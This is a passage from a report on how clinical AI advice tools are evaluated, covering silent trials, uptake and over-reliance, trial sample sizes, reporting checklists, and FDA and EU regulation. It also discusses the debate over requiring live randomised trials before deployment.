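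Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons went on to operate, so the final score may partly reflect how well the model predicts what surgeons do, and a silent trial can't fix that.

A silent trial also shows what staff decide without the advice. Once the outcomes are known, the team can count the cases in which staff were wrong and the model was right, and check whether the model's answer came early enough to use. Few teams seem to do this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUC and similar scores, but far fewer checked the output against the patient's actual condition. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't directly show that advice reduces workload, because no one uses the advice.

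In the United States, silent trials usually qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. But researchers may have to wait a year to learn who was ill. To shorten the wait, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome correlated with the one that matters. Researchers also need a plan for cases where the hidden output correctly identifies a serious problem. Someone could review the output each week, after the doctors have decided but while there is still time to treat the patient.

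### Users, then patients

The silent trial gives two of the numbers in the accounting formula for assisted accuracy, and a controlled experiment measures the other two, uptake and over-reliance. Suppose the silent trial finds that staff are wrong and the model is right in 12 of every 100 cases, and that staff are right and the model is wrong in 10. Whether the advice helps then depends on how often staff would follow the model in the 12 cases (uptake) and in the 10 (over-reliance).

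| Uptake | Over-reliance | Change in right decisions per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | +5.0 |
| 30% | 30% | +0.6 |
| 30% | 50% | −1.4 |

The model's held-out accuracy is the same in all three rows. A team that found the second result should probably stop, because staff would read advice on 100 patients and make less than one additional correct decision.

Like a small expert study, the experiment should include many cases in which the model is wrong. It also needs a group that never gets advice. Without such a group, Bentegeac and colleagues would have overstated the gain in their nephrology trial by about 12 points.

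The first live study should be small and include someone who can catch mistakes. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the kidney team was moving on to a clinical trial. In the planned design, one clinician drafts a plan, sees the model's prediction and may revise the plan. A second clinician, who doesn't know whether the prediction changed the plan, makes the final decision. The team can learn how often the prediction changes plans while the second clinician protects patients from bad plans.

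A small study can't rule out rare harm. If none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%. Larger trials therefore need to keep monitoring for harm. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Live use also reveals technical faults. Agweyu and colleagues report that a configuration error briefly gave some officers access to the assistant when they were meant to work without it.

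A hospital can randomise the rollout by drawing lots for the order in which wards get the system. Every ward gets it eventually, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison group. Few hospitals could install a system everywhere on the same day, so this may add little time. The analysis has to account for other changes over the same months, such as a flu season.

### How many patients a trial needs

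Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients and a hospital hopes that advice will cut this to 1.5%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with advice. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.020 and 0.015, the trial needs about 10,800 patients per group.

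That figure holds only if patients' results are independent, but patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 for this reason and allowed for losing touch with 10% of patients. The last column includes the same two adjustments.

| Fall in failures | Patients per group, if independent | Total after adjustment |
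|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 36,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 244,000 |

The Kenyan trial was designed for the first row, with a target of 9,000 patients. A trial for the second row would need around 400 officers with 90 patients each. Following the same 100 officers for longer would not be enough, because the multiplier of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per officer and grows with that number. By the standard formula, 100 officers could never provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients would, however many people they treated, and the trial needs 21,600.

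### Better decisions or better outcomes

Trials can be much smaller if they measure decisions instead of patient outcomes, because wrong decisions are more common than bad outcomes. To detect a fall in wrong diagnoses from 30% to 25%, researchers need about 1,250 patients per group before allowing for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues describe the choice of what to measure as an open problem for general-purpose assistants. A measure tied to one disease leaves out most of what the assistant does, while a trial of deaths and hospital admissions would be too large for most budgets. They considered extending their own trial to study deaths and admissions but decided against it.

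Better decisions are stronger evidence of better outcomes when doctors already know that the treatment helps. If good trials have shown that a drug saves lives, for example, giving it to more of the right patients is strong evidence of benefit. Finding more cancers is weaker evidence, since some of them might never have caused harm.

Researchers should also measure decisions that the software can't write by itself. It could write the notes in the Kenyan trial, so the drugs a patient receives or the tests a laboratory carries out are safer measures, as long as the reviewers don't know which clinicians had the software's advice.

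A reasonable compromise is to make experts' decisions the main measure and count bad outcomes as a safety check. With 1,250 patients per group and a 2% failure rate in both, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 1.1 percentage points either way. The trial could rule out a rise in the failure rate from 2% to more than about 3.1%, but it could miss a smaller rise that still matters.

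### After installation

*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends watching for new scanners, changes in the patient population, worse results in particular subgroups, and failures. The hospital should also record which version of the model produced each piece of advice and give someone the authority to switch the system off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for such arrangements but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

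### How rarely researchers run live trials

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| Material used | Studies |
|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 |
| Real patient data | 1,048 |
| – of which prospective randomised trials | 19 |

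The 19 trials make up 0.4% of all the studies and 1.8% of those with real patient data. They don't include randomised experiments on written cases, such as the nephrology trial, so the literature has more evidence on how doctors use advice than these 19 trials alone. But at least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30.

*Large language models in healthcare quality management* summarises an earlier review by Bedi and colleagues, in which only 5% of 519 studies used real patient data. The share was 23% in the review by Chen and colleagues. The two reviews may have defined real patient data differently, but researchers do seem to be using it more often. Comparisons of care with and without advice have increased much less.

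### What reporting guidelines ask

Medical researchers have agreed on checklists for reporting several of these tests. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, covers studies that build or test a prediction model. Its 27 items include where the data came from, how the researchers chose the sample size and handled missing values, and how well the model did on measures such as calibration. A related checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, covers language models.

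DECIDE-AI (2022) is for the first small studies in live care. Researchers who follow it report who the users were, how they were trained, how often they departed from the advice and what went wrong. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials, such as which version of the model was used, how poor inputs were handled and how the model's output fed into decisions. The Kenyan researchers followed CONSORT-AI and reported that the assistant ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

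These checklists make studies easier to judge, but they don't specify which studies a developer must run or what result is good enough. Researchers could follow TRIPOD+AI in full without ever showing the model to a doctor. Silent trials have no formal guideline yet. An international group called CANAIRI is working on one, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

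### What the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but some advice software doesn't count as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

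A ranked list of possible diagnoses can meet all four conditions. The FDA also says it won't enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Device rules still apply to software for urgent decisions, because a doctor may have no time to review its reasons. For example, they cover software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, whereas software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of one from familiar measurements can fall outside them.

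For exempt software, the FDA recommends that developers give users a plain description of how they built and validated the model, including results from clinical studies. A developer can sell exempt software without showing the FDA that doctors decide better with it, or even that the model is accurate. The exemption relies on doctors to catch mistakes by reviewing the reasons for the software's advice. But in the experiment with nursing students, notes on the relevant data didn't protect people from misleading predictions.

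For software that does count as a device, the evidence depends on what it does. Under FDA rules, software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion is cancer needs a study showing that they do better with it. For software that moves urgent scans up the queue, companies have usually relied on the model's own accuracy and speed. This distinction makes sense because a scan moves up the queue whether or not a radiologist agrees with the model.

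The FDA may soon change its approach to generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, it proposed asking for more evidence when software acts more independently or when a wrong output would do more harm. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026) describes the proposed "competency assessment", which is modelled on how doctors train. A model would first take benchmark tests and then go through "clinical confirmation". For advice, it matters a great deal how much this second step would involve real users. The discussion paper changes no policy, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes, and the FDA received hundreds of comments on it. In January the agency withdrew its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the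 Menu* (2026).

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers more advice software. Programs that inform diagnosis or treatment generally need approval from an independent body before sale, and the maker must supply a clinical evaluation. Under official guidance from 2020, makers should provide evidence that the output is scientifically linked to the condition, that the software processes its data correctly, and that the results are clinically relevant in the intended patients. Past records can provide much of this evidence, so a maker may be able to rely on the model's performance alone.

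The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. Makers must state a system's accuracy and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. Neither EU law generally requires a randomised comparison of professionals with and without the advice.

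### The dispute over live trials

Many researchers want much more evidence before AI models are widely used. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They recommend trials at several centres, in real workflows, with plans published in advance. Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, wants silent trials to become mandatory. The history of mammography software, which American radiologists adopted on the strength of early tests, supports the case for gathering more evidence first.

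Critics reply that by the time a trial's results are published, no one may be using the model it tested. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call the result a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what such systems can do. The delay is a serious problem for conclusions about the model, but less so for conclusions about how people respond to its advice, because a better model wouldn't necessarily persuade the Kenyan officers to act on more of its red alerts.

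People may also refuse to give up AI for half of their work. In METR's second trial of software developers, one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and a design in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none. That design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might decline to take part. This is a reason to test early, since fewer people will object to working without a tool before they depend on it.

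Delaying deployment can also harm patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the assistant prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 prevented to one extra. If the main estimate is right, a one-year delay at clinics that see 100,000 patients a year would lead to 500 avoidable failures. At the ends of the interval, the delay would lead to 1,300 avoidable failures or prevent 100 that the assistant would have caused. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that overly strict or lax rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that sell such tools, but patients are still worse off when a good one arrives late. This objection is weaker against a staggered rollout, because some patients get the tool straight away.

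### Three compromises

The first compromise is to ask for more evidence where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. Advice about placing a child in foster care would then need more evidence than code suggestions, which a programmer can delete in seconds. The FDA's discussion paper takes a similar approach, but it also lowers the demands on software that only informs decisions. That could be a mistake for advice, because predictions misled the nursing students even though they were free to ignore them. Small harms also add up when millions of people use a tool.

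Regulators can also let companies gather evidence while a product is in use. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can sell a product without prior authorisation while they collect real-world data on it. The data will have the same problems as usage logs unless it includes a similar group of patients who don't get the product.

A second compromise is to run a trial of the whole workflow and then check each new model offline. The trial shows whether people read this kind of advice and act on it sensibly, and the offline test shows whether the new model's answers are at least as good as the old one's. But comparing total accuracy isn't enough. Suppose an update corrects 10 answers in 100 and spoils 4, so that accuracy rises by six points. Suppose also that experts could already get the 10 right without help but needed the model for the 4. If over-reliance is 10%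 and uptake is 50%, they gain 1 right decision from the corrected answers and lose 2 from the spoiled ones. The offline test should therefore include the experts' unaided answers and a count of the cases that only the old model got right. If an update also changes the wording, speed or number of alerts, the team should repeat the controlled experiment.

The third option is to keep randomising for as long as the system is in use. A hospital could withhold advice from a random 10% of cases. To detect a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, it would need about 67,000 independent patients, three times as many as a trial with equal groups. But only 6,700 of them would go without advice, compared with 10,800 in the equal-group trial. The result would describe the service as it changes over the years, rather than one outdated model.

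Withholding advice for one patient in ten can bias the estimate of how useful the advice is. A doctor who has advice for the other nine may get out of practice and do worse on the tenth, which would make the advice look more useful than it is. She may also apply what she learned from the advice to the tenth patient, which would make it look less useful. The hospital would have to stop withholding advice once the benefit was clear. If doctors refuse to work without AI, the hospital could randomly assign each case to the old version or the new one. Every case would still get advice, and the comparison would directly test whether the higher-scoring model is the better adviser. This trial would need more cases, because the difference between two versions is usually smaller than the difference between advice and no advice.

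### When held-out accuracy may be enough

Held-out accuracy helps a developer choose which version to put into a user study. It may also be enough to approve an update that fixes errors without creating new ones, if a trial has already shown that the workflow helps and users still see the advice in the same form.

For a new tool, held-out accuracy can be enough evidence if users can check each suggestion quickly and reliably and undo mistakes easily. Code completion with good automated tests is one example. Suggesting synthesis routes to a chemist may be another, if she can spot an unsound route before she spends a week in the laboratory on it. If she can't, the developer should find out how often chemists like her are misled, which a top-k score doesn't measure.
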